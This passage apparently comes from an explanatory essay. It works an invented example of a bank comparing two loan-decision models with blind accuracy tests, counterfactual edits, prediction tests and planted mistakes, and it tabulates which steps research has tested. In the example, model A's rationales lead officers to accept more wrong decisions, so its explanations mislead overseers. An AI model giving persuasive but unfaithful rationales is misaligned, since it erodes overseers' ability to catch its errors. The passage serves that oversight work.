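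### One procedure for two loan models

The steps fit together as follows, with invented results for models A and B.

The bank decides which differences matter, and how bad it is to accept a wrong decision compared with rejecting a right one, before it sees any output. It then runs both models on the same 1,000 applications with known outcomes and hides the rationales. A is right on 850 and B on 800. A alone is right on 99 applications and B alone on 49, so A's five-point lead has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

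An analyst then reads the rationales for those 148 applications and lists suspicious reasons. The bank tests these, along with postcode and other factors it has ruled out, by changing one detail of an application at a time. It rejects any model that relies on postcode more than its limit allows, however accurate the model is. Here both models pass.

Next, officers try to predict each model's decisions on altered applications, with and without its rationales. A's rationales raise their accuracy by one point and B's by six. This is a reason not to rely on A's rationales, though it doesn't mean B is the better model.

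Finally, the bank gives officers a mixture of right and wrong decisions from each model. Some officers see the rationales and others don't.

| What officers see | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted per 100 applications | Right decisions rejected per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with rationales | 95% | 60% | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| A without rationales | 92% | 35% | 5.3 | 6.8 |
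| B with rationales | 90% | 40% | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Officers accept fewer wrong decisions and reject fewer right ones when they use A without rationales than when they use B with them. Compared with showing A's rationales, hiding them leads officers to accept fewer wrong decisions but reject more right ones. The bank should choose A and hide its rationales from officers, unless rejecting a right decision is at least about one and a half times as bad as accepting a wrong one. If the bank had only asked officers which model they approved of more often, it would also have picked A, but it would have kept the rationales, which make A's mistakes harder to notice.

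Researchers have tested some of these steps much more thoroughly than others.

| Step | What researchers have tested | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy on the same cases | The statistics, on real leaderboards | That hiding rationales first leads overseers to choose better models |
| Change inputs to check suspicions | The method, on many language models | Using overseers' reading of rationales to decide what to change |
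| Predict decisions on altered inputs | The test, with people and with AI predictors | Using the scores to choose between models |
| Give rationales a common style | The effect of rewriting on an AI predictor, which was discouraging | That it improves people's choices (optional, and not used above) |
| Plant known mistakes | Measuring how many people accept | Discounting approval separately for each officer and model |
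| Keep rationales out of the reward | Training that grades traces and training that doesn't, in a few cases | That buyers end up with better models |

The full procedure also appears to be untested. A trial could assign some teams of overseers to follow it and others to read rationales freely, then compare how accurate their chosen models are on new cases. Both groups should have equal time, because the procedure takes far more work than reading a few explanations.
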